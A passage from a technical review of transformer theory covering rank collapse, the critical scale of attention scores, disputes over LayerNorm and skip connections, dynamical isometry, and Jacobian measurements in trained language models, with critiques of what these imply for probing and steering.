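Pre-norm resists rank collapse better than post-norm because it never rescales the residual stream. The stream grows, while each attention layer adds a vector of limited length, so later layers have a smaller relative effect. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in 48-layer text-generating models with random weights. Under a causal mask, near-uniform attention averages over all tokens up to the current one. When they subtracted this average from the attention matrix, most of the growth in similarity between tokens disappeared. The models' feed-forward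 layers, which lowered the similarity slightly, use SwiGLU, a gated design that multiplies two projections of the input. One of these projections can take either sign, so the outputs do not share the positive component that makes plain ReLU outputs more alike.

Collapse also obstructs training. If all tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the query and key matrices has no effect, and Noci and colleagues prove that their gradients are zero. For tokens with similarity ρ, the expected squared gradient for queries and keys is proportional to (1 − ρ)², so at ρ = 0.9 it is a hundredth of its value for uncorrelated tokens. The gradient for the value matrix grows with ρ. This imbalance may explain why transformers usually need optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. After rescaling the branches and the attention scores, Noci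 and colleagues trained a translation model with plain gradient descent to a quality score (BLEU) of 35.7, compared with 35.4 for a standard transformer trained with Adam.

### The critical scale of the attention scores

Attention is uniform only if the scores are small. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated what happens when the scores are larger, for random weights and very long prompts. They write the standard deviation of the scores as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens and β is a constant set by the initial query and key weights.

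The reason for this scaling is a competition inside the softmax. Among T independent Gaussian scores, the largest is about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the mean, so its exponential is about T^(β√2). The expected sum of all T exponentials is T^(1 + β²/2). For small β, the sum is far larger than any one term, and attention spreads over the prompt. At β = √2 the two exponents are equal, and beyond that point a few terms dominate. Similar tokens receive similar scores, which cancel in the softmax, so a prompt of similar tokens needs a larger β. For tokens normalised to q = 1 with similarity ρ, the critical scale is

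β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ))

and one attention layer without a skip connection changes the similarity to

ρ′ = 1 if β < β_c

ρ′ = ρ / (1 − √(2(1 − ρ))/β) if β > β_c

With β = 2 and ρ = 0.2, the critical scale is √(2/0.8) = 1.58, which is below β. The square root in the update rule is √1.6 = 1.265, and half of that is 0.632, so the new similarity is 0.2/(1 − 0.632) = 0.54. After normalisation, the tokens enter the next layer with this higher similarity, which raises the critical scale to √(2/0.456) = 2.09. This is above β, so the second layer collapses the tokens to a similarity of one.

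A larger β only delays the collapse. With β = 5, the same tokens collapse at the eighth layer instead of the second. Each layer makes tokens that are neither orthogonal nor identical more similar, which raises the critical scale, so any fixed β eventually falls below it.

Large scores cause a separate failure, entropy collapse. Above the critical scale, the squared attention weights of a token sum to about 1 − β_c/β. In the example this is 0.21, which corresponds to attending to roughly five tokens, however long the prompt. The random weights determine which five, regardless of meaning. These tokens therefore differ from attention sinks, which trained models learn to attend to heavily. Skip connections do not prevent entropy collapse. In Giorlandino and Goldt's experiments, 60-layer BERT models that started in either rank collapse or entropy collapse failed to train. Only models with both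 small scores and strong skip connections trained successfully.

That combination seems paradoxical, because they also prove that below the critical scale the query and key gradients vanish in long prompts, even if the tokens are diverse. They suggest that the embeddings receive gradients through the skip connections from the first training step, so training quickly destroys the random arrangement of tokens that the proof assumes.

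Standard starting weights are well inside the rank-collapse regime. They give attention scores a standard deviation of about one, which for 1,024 tokens means β = 0.38. This at least roughly supports Noci and colleagues' assumption of uniform attention. In prompts of realistic length, the transition is gradual and starts at about half the critical scale. In causal models, early tokens attend to too little of the prompt for the theory to apply, and collapse appears only among later tokens.

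### Collapse in depth, in width and into clusters

The theorem of Dong and colleagues describes what happens as layers are added. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) describes a collapse within a single attention layer as the prompt gets longer. The paper calls this rank collapse in width, where width means the number of tokens, T, not the dimension of their vectors. A random attention matrix has one singular value near 1, which corresponds to averaging all tokens equally. The others shrink like 1/√T, because in a longer prompt each token averages over more others and the random variations cancel.

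When tokens start with a similarity of 0.2 and attention scores have a standard deviation of one, finite-size versions of Giorlandino and Goldt's averages give a similarity after one layer of 0.97 for 128 tokens, 0.996 for 1,024 and 0.9995 for 8,192. The distance between tokens falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of tokens. Nait Saada and colleagues found collapse in both depth and width in untrained models of the BERT family.

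Whether the tokens count as collapsed depends on the measure. Nait Saada and colleagues prove their result for orthonormal tokens and the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. They show that the stable rank of XXᵀ, where X is the token matrix, tends to one, and they describe this as the tokens converging to a single point. But the singular values of XXᵀ are the squares of those of X, and with scores of standard deviation one, the stable rank of X itself tends to e, about 2.7. The cosine similarity of initially orthonormal tokens after the layer is then only about 1/e, or 0.37, at any prompt length, so the theorem does not establish that these tokens become alike. Prompts whose tokens start out somewhat similar do collapse, as the numbers for similarity 0.2 show. *KiteNorm* reports that different measures of rank collapse behave similarly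 in practice, which may be true of typical prompts but is not true of orthonormal tokens.

*KiteNorm* (2026), a paper on normalisation in deep transformers, uses the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, which has the advantage of directly measuring how alike the tokens are.

Tokens can also gather into several groups instead of one. Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) model tokens as particles that attract one another on a sphere. According to Wu and colleagues, they prove exponential convergence to a single point when all value matrices are the identity. Before that, separate clusters can persist for a very long time. For example, if the attention score of two unit vectors is κ times their cosine similarity, and the tokens form two equal groups at right angles, each token gives the other group a total weight of 1/(1 + e^κ). With κ = 2 this weight is 12 per cent and the groups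 merge within about four layers, but with κ = 10 it is 0.005 per cent and merging takes about 1,100 layers. Clusters that merge this slowly are effectively permanent in a network of ordinary depth, even though they would collapse fully in the limit. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a similar state in GPT-2 Medium, where many tokens, but not all, have a mutual similarity of one. Its appendix calls this partial rank collapse.

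### The dispute over LayerNorm, skip connections and dropout

Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation (LayerNorm) plays no role in rank collapse. They treated it as a matrix multiplying the token matrix from the right, where the value matrix could absorb it. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a mistake, because LayerNorm rescales each token by a different factor, which amounts to multiplying from the left.

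They then show that the mistake matters, using an example with a causal mask and two tokens of two entries each. The first token attends to itself, the second attends equally to both, and the value matrix turns (a, b) into (a, wa + b). With w = 2, the first token at (0, 1) and the second at (−0.5, −0.87), the average of the two is (−0.25, 0.07), which the value matrix turns into (−0.25, −0.43). Rescaling this to length one returns the second token to (−0.5, −0.87), at an angle of 150 degrees to the first. Without the rescaling, the second token would enter the next layer at half its length, the first token would dominate the average, and the two would converge.

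Wu and colleagues also prove that, even with LayerNorm, tokens still collapse if the value matrices are orthogonal and the starting tokens meet mild conditions. Orthogonal matrices preserve angles, and random value matrices roughly do too, which is why normalisation leaves the similarity unchanged in Giorlandino and Goldt's calculation. In untrained BERT models, Wu and colleagues found that adding LayerNorm to pure attention kept the tokens from converging. But they measured the absolute distance of tokens from their mean, which also falls when all vectors get shorter, so part of the difference between the models with and without LayerNorm may be due to scale.

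Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that LayerNorm is exactly neutral with respect to rank. The core of the argument is sound, because multiplying rows by nonzero numbers cannot change a matrix's rank, and subtracting each token's mean entry changes it only in special cases. The stronger theorem, that LayerNorm preserves the affine rank (the dimension of the smallest flat surface through all the token vectors), is false as stated. Three distinct points on a line that misses the origin have affine rank one, but after rescaling to equal length they lie on an arc and have affine rank two.

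Even the sound part does not contradict Wu and colleagues. In their example, the two tokens form a matrix of rank two after every finite number of layers, with or without LayerNorm. The two cases differ only in the limit, which cannot be determined from the exact rank at each layer. Cirrincione describes their finding as slower collapse, but Wu and colleagues prove that collapse never happens for some value matrices and a range of inputs.

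Cirrincione also claims that skip connections generically prevent collapse, since for fixed weights and "almost every" rank-deficient input, attention with a skip connection raises the rank. But rank-deficient matrices have measure zero among all matrices, so a statement that ignores sets of measure zero need not hold for any of them. The claim fails in the most important case, where all tokens are identical. Attention then gives every token the same output, and adding that output to identical vectors leaves them identical. No later layer of a standard block can separate them. The results of Noci and colleagues are a better guide, showing that skip connections delay collapse and that the length of the delay depends on the scale of the branches.

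*Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropout as a simple remedy. As in feed-forward networks, dropout keeps the similarity from settling at one. If it switches off a share p of the entries, two identical vectors have an expected similarity of 1 − p afterwards. This may keep query and key gradients from vanishing, but the differences dropout creates are noise and contain no information about the tokens. As an alternative, Kedia and colleagues scale down the branches, much as Noci and colleagues do, and have trained models with hundreds of layers this way.

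Another remedy is to subtract the average. Nait Saada and colleagues subtract 1/T from every attention weight, which removes the large singular value. Giorlandino and Goldt subtract the mean of the values, and in preliminary tests their modified 30-layer models trained in conditions where ordinary attention failed. If attention is exactly uniform, though, the subtraction makes the attention output zero, and only the skip connection transmits a signal.

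### Why exact rank says little about effective rank

Nearly every random or measured matrix has full rank, so a theorem that guarantees a rank above one rules out very little. The table shows this for 1,024 token vectors of equal length, with the same similarity ρ between every pair, in a space of at least 1,024 dimensions.

| Similarity ρ | Exact rank | Effective rank, unsquared | Effective rank, squared |
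|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,024 | 996 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 950 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 756 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 1,024 | 341 | 1.1 |

One singular value belongs to the shared direction and grows with ρ, while the other 1,023 shrink together without reaching zero, so the exact rank never changes. At ρ = 0.99, the effective rank is close to 1 when computed from squared singular values but still in the hundreds when computed from unsquared ones. Subtracting the mean token would hide the collapse, because the effective rank would then be 1,023 in every row.

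Wu and colleagues observed this combination in trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models. The token matrices kept full rank, with their smallest singular values well above zero, while the tokens gradually concentrated in a narrow region.

### What a probe for token identity or position would lose

A probe for token identity predicts which word is at a position, and a probe for position predicts where in the prompt a vector comes from. Both must give different answers for different tokens of the same prompt, but after full collapse every token in the prompt has the same vector. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a position probe can be right about only one token, and an identity probe can do no better than always predicting the prompt's most frequent word. Training on more data or using a nonlinear probe would not help.

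The closest measurement comes from models that collapsed during training. Wang, Han and colleagues trained a 48-layer post-norm model that was stable at one learning rate but collapsed after about 2,600 steps at a slightly higher one. In such runs, the loss stayed near that of a model that predicts every word from its overall frequency, regardless of the text. They did not train probes, and poor output alone does not prove that the information is gone. But they do prove that when a prompt's final token vectors are nearly identical, the loss cannot fall far below that of the word-frequency model.

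The attention mask determines whether the shared vector still describes the whole prompt. In a model like BERT, the shared vector can do so because it is an average over all tokens, and a probe for the prompt's topic might work on it. In a causal model, the first token's vector depends only on the first token, so if the other tokens' vectors have become equal to it, they contain no more information than it does. If every prompt also begins with the same marker, the vectors would be the same for all prompts, and the dataset matrix would collapse as well.

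Near-collapse with skip connections is much less harmful. Under uniform attention, each vector is still the token's original embedding plus a vector common to the prompt, apart from rescaling. After 12 post-norm layers, the similarity in the earlier example is 0.999, but the relative distance between tokens is 0.044, about 700 times the error that 16-bit rounding causes along one direction at width 4,096. A linear probe can read a difference of that size. If the common vector is the same for all prompts, the probe's threshold offsets it. If it varies between prompts along the probe's direction, it acts as noise, which can be removed by subtracting the mean of each prompt's token vectors.

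Without a skip connection, collapse in width makes a token's deviation from the average shrink like 1/√T, where T is the prompt length. For a probe trained on prompts of 128 tokens, the deviations would be an eighth as large in prompts of 8,192 tokens. Rescaling would correct for this as long as the noise is small.

If 1,000 tokens have merged into ten groups, a probe can give at most ten different answers, so a position probe can be right for at most ten tokens. A probe for something coarser, such as whether a token is a noun or a verb, might still do well if the groups follow that distinction.

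After entropy collapse, the vectors at different positions remain distinct but represent the wrong tokens. Without a skip connection, the vector at each position is a mixture of the few tokens it attends to, and a probe may identify those tokens more easily than the token at that position. The effective rank can still be high, so measuring it would not reveal this problem. With a skip connection, the original embedding is still part of the sum, but the probe has to separate it from what was added from randomly chosen tokens.

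## Dynamical isometry and the Jacobians of trained language models

The Jacobian describes how much a small change to one activation vector grows or shrinks by the time it reaches a later layer, whereas correlation maps and rank collapse concern separate inputs or tokens. Theorists first studied Jacobians to find starting weights that let deep networks train quickly. More recent measurements on trained language models have led to the claim that only a handful of features can travel from a model's input to its output.

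### Isometry and the weaker condition on the mean

The singular values of a Jacobian J are the factors by which it stretches small changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If a change δ points in a random direction, the expected squared length of Jδ is |δ|² times the mean squared singular value. In a random feed-forward network of L layers, this mean is χ^L, where χ is the same quantity that distinguishes the ordered phase from the chaotic one. On the boundary between the phases, χ equals one, so the mean does too.

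A network can erase small changes in most directions even when the mean squared singular value of its Jacobian is one. For example, if one of 100 singular values is 10 and the other 99 are zero, their mean square is 1, but changes along 99 of the 100 directions vanish. Dynamical isometry excludes such cases by requiring every singular value to be near one, which approximately preserves the lengths of all small changes and the angles between them.

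Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) calculated the full distribution of the singular values σ of the input-output Jacobian for wide random networks in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*. The variance v of the squared singular values, after scaling their mean to one, measures how far a network is from isometry and is zero when isometry is perfect. The participation ratio of a d × d Jacobian, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, equals d/(1 + v) and is a rough count of the directions that contribute substantially to Σσ².

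The calculation uses free probability to combine the weight matrices with the diagonal matrices of slopes. Free probability assigns a function to each random matrix, and the function for a product of matrices is the product of their functions. This works only if the matrices are "free", which roughly means that their preferred directions are unrelated. In 2017 freeness was an assumption, and not an obvious one, because the slopes depend on the same weights that they multiply. *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (Collins and Hayase, 2021) proved freeness for random orthogonal weights. The proof uses the fact that rotating a layer's weights around its incoming activation vector doesn't change the network's output. The slopes therefore depend on the weights through only one direction per layer, which becomes negligible as the width grows.

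### Which random networks can reach isometry

In a linear network, J is the product of the weight matrices. If each matrix is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, the product is too, and isometry is perfect at any depth. Pennington and colleagues credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) with showing that the number of passes through the data needed to train a linear network grows with depth if the weights are Gaussian, but not if they are orthogonal. A Gaussian matrix stretches some directions more than others, and this unevenness compounds across layers, giving v = L.

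ReLU breaks isometry in a single layer. Its slope is 0 for half of the units and 1 for the rest, so a layer with orthogonal weights and the standard scaling has half its singular values at zero and half at √2. No choice of weights avoids this. A sigmoidal function such as tanh is nearly straight around zero, so small activations keep almost all units in that range. Hard tanh, which is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside, is the easiest case to calculate. If a share p of the units is on the straight part and the weights are orthogonal, v = L(1 − p)/p. To keep v around one, the share of saturated units must be no more than about 1/L.

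The formulas of Pennington and colleagues give these values for 100 layers on the boundary χ = 1:

| Network | Largest singular value | v | Participation ratio, share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal weights | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Linear, Gaussian weights | 16.5 | 100 | 1% |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | 16.4 | 100 | 1% |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 23.3 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Hard tanh, orthogonal weights, 1% of units saturated | 1.65 | 1 | 50% |

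All five networks satisfy the weaker condition on the mean. To see whether the rest of the distribution affects training, Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks on small images, all starting on the boundary. The most isometric network, with tanh and orthogonal weights, learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network with each of the four optimisers they used. Isometry lasted for some time into training. Networks that began slightly nonlinear stayed closer to isometry later, learned faster and were more accurate on new images than those that began perfectly isometric.

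A network can have perfect isometry and still make the representations of different inputs converge. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes a result by Murray and colleagues (2022) showing that this happens in networks with orthogonal weights and activation functions like the absolute value, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A single layer of such a network raises the similarity of two orthogonal inputs from 0 to 2/π, or about 0.64. These functions fold the space of activations, so points close together keep their distance, while points far apart can end up in the same place. A Jacobian describes the network only near one input, so it cannot show whether distant inputs have been mapped together.

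### Skip connections and the size of the branches

With a skip connection, the Jacobian of a layer is I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of the branch. If R is small, every singular value is close to one whatever the nonlinearity. In *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019) gave the weights a variance proportional to 1/L and found that the distribution of singular values in a deep, wide network depends only on c, the mean squared singular value of R summed over all layers. Expanding their formula gives v = 2c, so the participation ratio is d/(1 + 2c) at any depth. This is 83 per cent of the width d for c = 0.1 and a third of it for c = 1.

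Most large language models do not shrink their branches in this way. Everett studied this case in feed-forward blocks with random weights, measuring the Jacobian's effective rank from its unsquared singular values. Without skip connections, the effective rank collapsed. With a skip connection around every fourth block, it fell through the blocks and recovered at each skip.

The outcome is determined by the branch-to-skip ratio r, which is the Frobenius norm of R (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by that of I. Multiplying out the product of the factors I + R gives one term for every path through the network, where a path takes either the skip or the branch at each layer. Of these paths, L!/(k!(L − k)!) take k branches. With random weights, their contributions add like the steps of a random walk, to a total size of about (r√L)^k/√k! relative to the skip. Depth and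 branch size therefore matter only through r√L, and the effective rank starts to fall when r√L reaches about one. This agrees with the result of Tarnowski and colleagues, whose c equals r²L when all layers have the same ratio.

The placement of normalisation controls how r changes with depth. In a post-norm network, r stays constant and the effective rank goes to zero. In a pre-norm network, r² falls like 1/l at layer l because the residual stream grows and later branches contribute relatively less. The sum of these squares grows only like the logarithm of the depth, which fits the plateau Everett measured. Normalisation also removes one direction from the gradient each time it rescales a vector, but Everett found that this accounts for at most 0.4 per cent of the full rank. When Everett trained such networks on small images, those whose Jacobians started with an effective rank of 1 or 2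 per cent of the width did little better than chance.

If nearly all of the Jacobian comes from paths that skip most branches, its rank is preserved, but the network acts like a collection of shallow networks whose outputs add up, and its layers have little chance to build on one another. In the extreme case where every branch outputs zero, isometry is perfect, but the layers only pass their input through unchanged.

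The Jacobian can also keep its rank while the activations collapse. Everett gave each branch a single weight matrix followed by ReLU. Every branch then added a positive vector to the residual stream, these vectors reinforced one another, and after many layers the activations for all inputs pointed in nearly the same direction. Real transformer blocks avoid this because a second matrix follows the nonlinearity and points each layer's contribution in a different direction. Once normalised, the networks with collapsed activations still trained to similar accuracy, on a task Everett describes as easy.

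### Why random attention falls short

Nait Saada and colleagues asked whether attention could reach isometry after the removal of its one large singular value, the one that averages all tokens. Their model is a stack of attention layers with Gaussian value matrices, no skip connections and no feed-forward layers. Its attention matrices are random and do not depend on the tokens. The Jacobian covers all tokens at once, and for prompts with as many tokens as each vector has entries, its squared singular values after ℓ layers have

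mean (σ_A σ_V)^(2ℓ)

variance ℓ(ℓ + 2)(σ_A σ_V)^(4ℓ)

where σ_A and σ_V set the spread of the attention weights and of the value matrix entries. Keeping the mean at one requires σ_A σ_V = 1, which leaves a variance of ℓ(ℓ + 2). For 12 layers that is 168, compared with 12 for a linear Gaussian network of the same depth.

Attention mixes tokens and the value matrices mix the entries within a token, so each squared singular value of the Jacobian is a product of two numbers, one from the chain of attention matrices and one from the chain of value matrices. Each chain behaves like a linear Gaussian network, so its numbers have a mean square of 1 + ℓ. Their product has a mean square of (1 + ℓ)², and subtracting the squared mean of one gives the variance in the formula, ℓ(ℓ + 2). Orthogonal value matrices would remove one of the two factors, but the attention matrices would still leave a variance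 of ℓ. The result rules out isometry for pure attention, but it does not apply to a transformer with skip connections, where small branches could bring the singular values back towards one.

### Measurements on three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts measured Jacobians in three trained models of practical size: Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, both with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per token vector, and Gemma 4 E4B, with 42 layers and 2,560 entries. They ran 1,000 text samples from Wikipedia through each model and kept the residual stream at the last token. They then passed each vector through a separate copy of every block and computed its exact Jacobian. For OLMo, they repeated this at step 0, step 471,000 and the end of pretraining.

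None of the trained models is close to isometry. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and isometry would make it about one. In Llama it was about a million in layers 0 to 4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million in the remaining layers. The extremes come mostly from changes in the smallest singular value. In all the trained models, it fell sharply at both ends of the network, while the largest was fairly stable across the middle and late layers. A condition number of a million can therefore mean that a layer nearly erases a few directions and scales the rest fairly evenly.

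The relative size of the branches also changed with depth. In Llama, the Frobenius norm of R was 96 per cent of the whole layer Jacobian's norm in the early layers and 52 per cent in the late ones. If R and I are roughly unrelated, the branch-to-skip ratio fell from about 3.6 to 0.6. A decrease with depth matches Everett's account of pre-norm networks, but the early ratio is large enough for the branches to dominate the skip connection.

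The product of all layer Jacobians, from the first layer to the last, had an effective rank (computed from squared singular values) of 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 at step 0 to about 42 after training, though a later table in the same paper gives 55.5 for the trained model. The drop from 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight, not the two orders of magnitude that Fernando and Guitchounts report.

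The real fall may well be larger, because the calculation kept only 512 singular values at each multiplication. This capped the effective rank of every OLMo and Llama product at 512, and the untruncated step-0 value could be much higher than 326. A single layer of the untrained OLMo, decomposed in full, had an effective rank of 4,006 out of 4,096. The truncation probably affects the value of 6.7 much less, because the discarded directions contribute little there.

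### Non-normality and the test that removes it

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The singular values of a normal matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs, are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix, the eigenvalues can be badly misleading about stretching. For example, the layer that turns (a, b) into (a + 10b, b) has singular values of about 10.1 and 0.1, even though both of its eigenvalues are 1. A change of 1 in b changes the output by (10, 1). The layer's effective rank, computed from the squared singular values, is 1.001, whereas the eigenvalues would suggest 2.

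Fernando and Guitchounts measured non-normality by the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. In OLMo before training (step 0), it averaged above 0.95 in the middle and late layers, and training lowered it, mostly in the middle layers. The near-symmetry of late layers comes from the skip connection, since the overlap for R alone, which excludes that connection, stayed below about 0.20 throughout Llama.

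They describe layers with low overlap as dominated by rotation, which is confusing because a rotation is a normal matrix and stretches nothing. They also report that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, and infer that trained transformers route information through rotating modes. But a random Gaussian matrix of size n has only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues, which is 51 for n = 4,096. Almost 99 per cent of its eigenvalues are therefore complex, and adding the identity does not change that, so the 98 per cent is what one would expect without any learned rotation.

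Their test of what causes the low effective rank is more informative. Any square matrix can be written as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q is a change to another perpendicular basis and Q* its inverse, Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when J is normal. In the example above, Q and Λ are both the identity, and N holds the single entry 10. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied N by a factor in every layer, left Q and Λ alone, and recomputed the product over all layers. In two control experiments they replaced N with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm, or kept N and Λ but drew a new random basis for each layer.

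| Change to every layer | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| None | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by a random matrix | 216 | 349 | |
| New random basis | 16.5 | 305 | |

Removing N barely changed the effective rank in the untrained OLMo, but in the trained OLMo it brought the effective rank nearly back to its step-0 value. In Llama, removing N raised the effective rank more than sixfold, but only to 45, far below the 216 obtained with a random N. Non-normality therefore explains most of the fall in OLMo but only part of the low value in Llama, where the eigenvalues and the bases of the layers must account for the rest.

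Training makes the branches larger, and larger branches lower the rank even when their weights are random, so comparing with step 0 alone cannot separate the effect of size from that of learned structure. The random replacement controls for size: a random N of the trained size still left an effective rank of 216 or more, so values like 7 or 55 reflect learned structure, not size alone.

A remaining technical weakness is that the recovered ranks could depend on the order in which the software happened to put the eigenvalues. The same matrix has many decompositions of this kind, because the eigenvalues can appear on the diagonal in any order. Reordering the eigenvalues changes both Q and the matrix left after removing N.

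The random-basis experiment shows that in OLMo the low rank appears only when the layers fit together. Fernando and Guitchounts had not detected this with a more direct measure of coordination. They compared the directions one layer writes to most strongly with those the next layer responds to most strongly, and found an overlap at or near chance in all three models. Strong alignment between neighbouring layers may instead be a warning sign of training failure. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) tracked the leading direction of each layer in a small language model and saw the alignment rise before training failed with exploding gradients. They prove that if every layer stretches its leading direction by at least M and neighbouring layers have an alignment of at least a, the product of all L layers stretches some direction by at least (aM)^L/a.

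Fernando and Guitchounts also grouped the 4,096 entries of the residual stream by how strongly their values correlate across texts. In 24 of the trained OLMo's 32 layers, entries linked to several groups affected the next layer more than entries linked to one, although the effects were moderate. This pattern was absent at step 0. But even in the untrained model, the groups explained more of the Jacobian than random groups did, so their existence is not evidence of learned organisation.

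### Does the bottleneck limit the number of features?

From the low effective rank, Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that training creates a bottleneck, which puts an upper limit on the number of independent features that "any single forward pass" can carry between the embedding and the output. On this reading, about seven features would get through Llama. The inference needs several premises that the paper does not spell out:

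- A feature reaches the output only if a small change along its direction does.
- Directions that the effective rank discounts are too weak to transmit anything.
- The measured matrix is the Jacobian of an actual forward pass.
- Each feature starts in the embedding of the token whose final vector is being examined.
- Every independent feature needs a direction of its own.

Suppose a layer passes on one of its 4,096 entries unchanged and applies tanh(10b), the squashing function from the earlier example, to the others, which are all either 1 or −1. The function is almost flat at those two values, so the effective rank of the Jacobian is 1 to many decimal places. Yet the output still contains the exact setting of 4,095 independent yes-or-no features. A Jacobian limits how many quantities can vary continuously and independently near one input, but it doesn't describe switches between distant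 states. Language models start from a finite list of token embeddings, so they have to distinguish separate points, and insensitivity to small errors around each point might even be useful.

Even for small changes, the exact rank sets the strict limit on how many directions get through. A finite condition number means that no singular value of a layer is zero, so a product of such layers has full rank, and in exact arithmetic all 4,096 directions pass through Llama. The effective rank does not measure how many of them arrive above the noise. If six singular values are 1 and the other 4,090 are 0.004, the effective rank is 6.8 when computed from squared values and about 1,270 from unsquared ones. A change along a weak direction still moves the final vector by 0.4 per cent of the change's length, which is over 60 times the error that 16-bit rounding causes along a single direction at this width.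 The measured singular values do span several orders of magnitude, so some directions may be lost, but counting them requires a stated noise level.

The test that removes N used each layer's mean Jacobian over the 1,000 samples. Fernando and Guitchounts do not specify whether the figure of 6.7 also comes from mean Jacobians, though mean Jacobians give a similar value, 7.1. A mean can have a higher or lower rank than the matrices being averaged. If the Jacobians for two inputs are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), each has rank one but their mean has rank two. If they are diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1), each has rank two but their mean has rank one. The product of the means can also differ from the mean of the products. If two successive layers both have slope 1 for one input and −1 for another, the combined slope is 1 for both inputs, but the product of the mean slopes is zero. Establishing a limit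 on "any single forward pass" therefore requires computing the products for individual inputs.

Even if those products also have an effective rank of about seven, the seven directions could differ from one input to the next. A model could then use thousands of directions across a large body of text, a few at a time, roughly as the superposition hypothesis would suggest. Comparing the leading directions for different inputs would test this. The bottleneck would be a fixed property of the network if the directions were the same for every input, but closer to a description of which features matter for each input if they changed with the topic or the syntax.

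Each block processed one token vector with no other tokens present, so all of the token's attention went to itself. In a causal model, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the effect of a token's embedding on its own final vector is a product of one matrix per layer. But the measured matrices differ from those on a normal prompt, where only part of a token's attention goes to itself and that share varies with the prompt's contents.

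More importantly, they leave out everything that reaches the last position from other positions. The prediction after "The capital of France is" depends on the word "France", whose embedding enters at an earlier position and reaches the last one through attention. For a prompt of T tokens, the Jacobian from all embeddings to the last vector has T blocks of 4,096 columns, and Fernando and Guitchounts estimated only one of them. That block describes how the current token influences a vector used mainly to predict the next one, so there is no reason to expect it to carry most of the features that the model uses.

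The model computes many features that interest researchers, such as whether a statement is true, in later layers, and no single embedding contains them. For such a feature, the relevant product of Jacobians starts at the layer where the feature appears. The effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, so products that start later are less restrictive. For the last layer of Llama alone, the effective rank was 436 out of a maximum of 512.

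A straight line can separate any one of a hundred points on a circle from the other 99. A linear readout can therefore detect any of a hundred mutually exclusive features in two dimensions. Seven dimensions do limit a network to seven quantities that vary continuously and independently, but "feature" has a much broader meaning in work on sparse autoencoders.

The measurements support the more modest claim that, near a typical input, the final vector at a position responds far more strongly to a few directions in that position's embedding than to the rest, and that training produces this concentration. Fernando and Guitchounts point to similar results from other groups, including Golden (2025), who found even lower ranks with a modified derivative that holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed. This agreement makes the concentration more credible, but it does not help justify inferring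 the number of features from sensitivity, because the other groups' methods also describe the network by linear maps.

### Steering, patching and features that are present but unused

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream at some layer to change a model's behaviour. If the vector is small, the Jacobian from that layer onwards predicts its effect. When only a few directions have large singular values, nearly all random vectors have little effect. In the example with six strong directions, a random vector has about one twenty-sixth of the effect of an equally long vector along a strong direction. Researchers often compare a steering vector with a random one of the same length. With such a Jacobian, a vector can beat this baseline just by overlapping with the strong directions, even if they are unrelated to the intended behaviour. A fairer control is a random combination of the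 strong directions, scaled to have the same predicted effect size as the steering vector.

When a layer's Jacobian is non-normal, the best direction for reading a property in a late layer can be a poor direction for changing it in an earlier one, even though a skip connection links the two. For example, if a layer turns (a, b) into (a + 10b, b), most of the variation in its output is in the first coordinate, so a probe trained there would probably pick out that coordinate. But the most effective intervention before the layer is to change b. This effect should be strongest in early and middle layers, where the measured overlap between input and output directions is lowest.

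Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt and reruns the model. This usually makes a large change, so it can detect switch-like features that a gradient would miss. Patching could also test the bottleneck claim directly, by splitting the difference between two prompts' activations into the part along the few sensitive directions and the remainder, then patching each separately. If the first part alone reproduced the effect of the full patch and the remainder did nothing, the sensitive directions would contain what the model uses at that position. If the remainder also changed the output, the local measurement would have missed part of the mechanism. Fernando and Guitchounts altered only the linear approximation of the network, so their experiments do not settle this.

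A probe may succeed on a feature that lies in an insensitive direction. Such features could be common in Llama, since its activations spread over thousands of directions while the measured sensitivity concentrates on a few. But a small singular value doesn't show that a feature is unused. The feature may have an effect only when it changes by a large enough amount, or attention may carry it to other tokens, so that it affects their vectors but hardly affects the final vector at its own position. Showing that it is unused requires changing it by a realistic amount and checking the outputs at all later positions.

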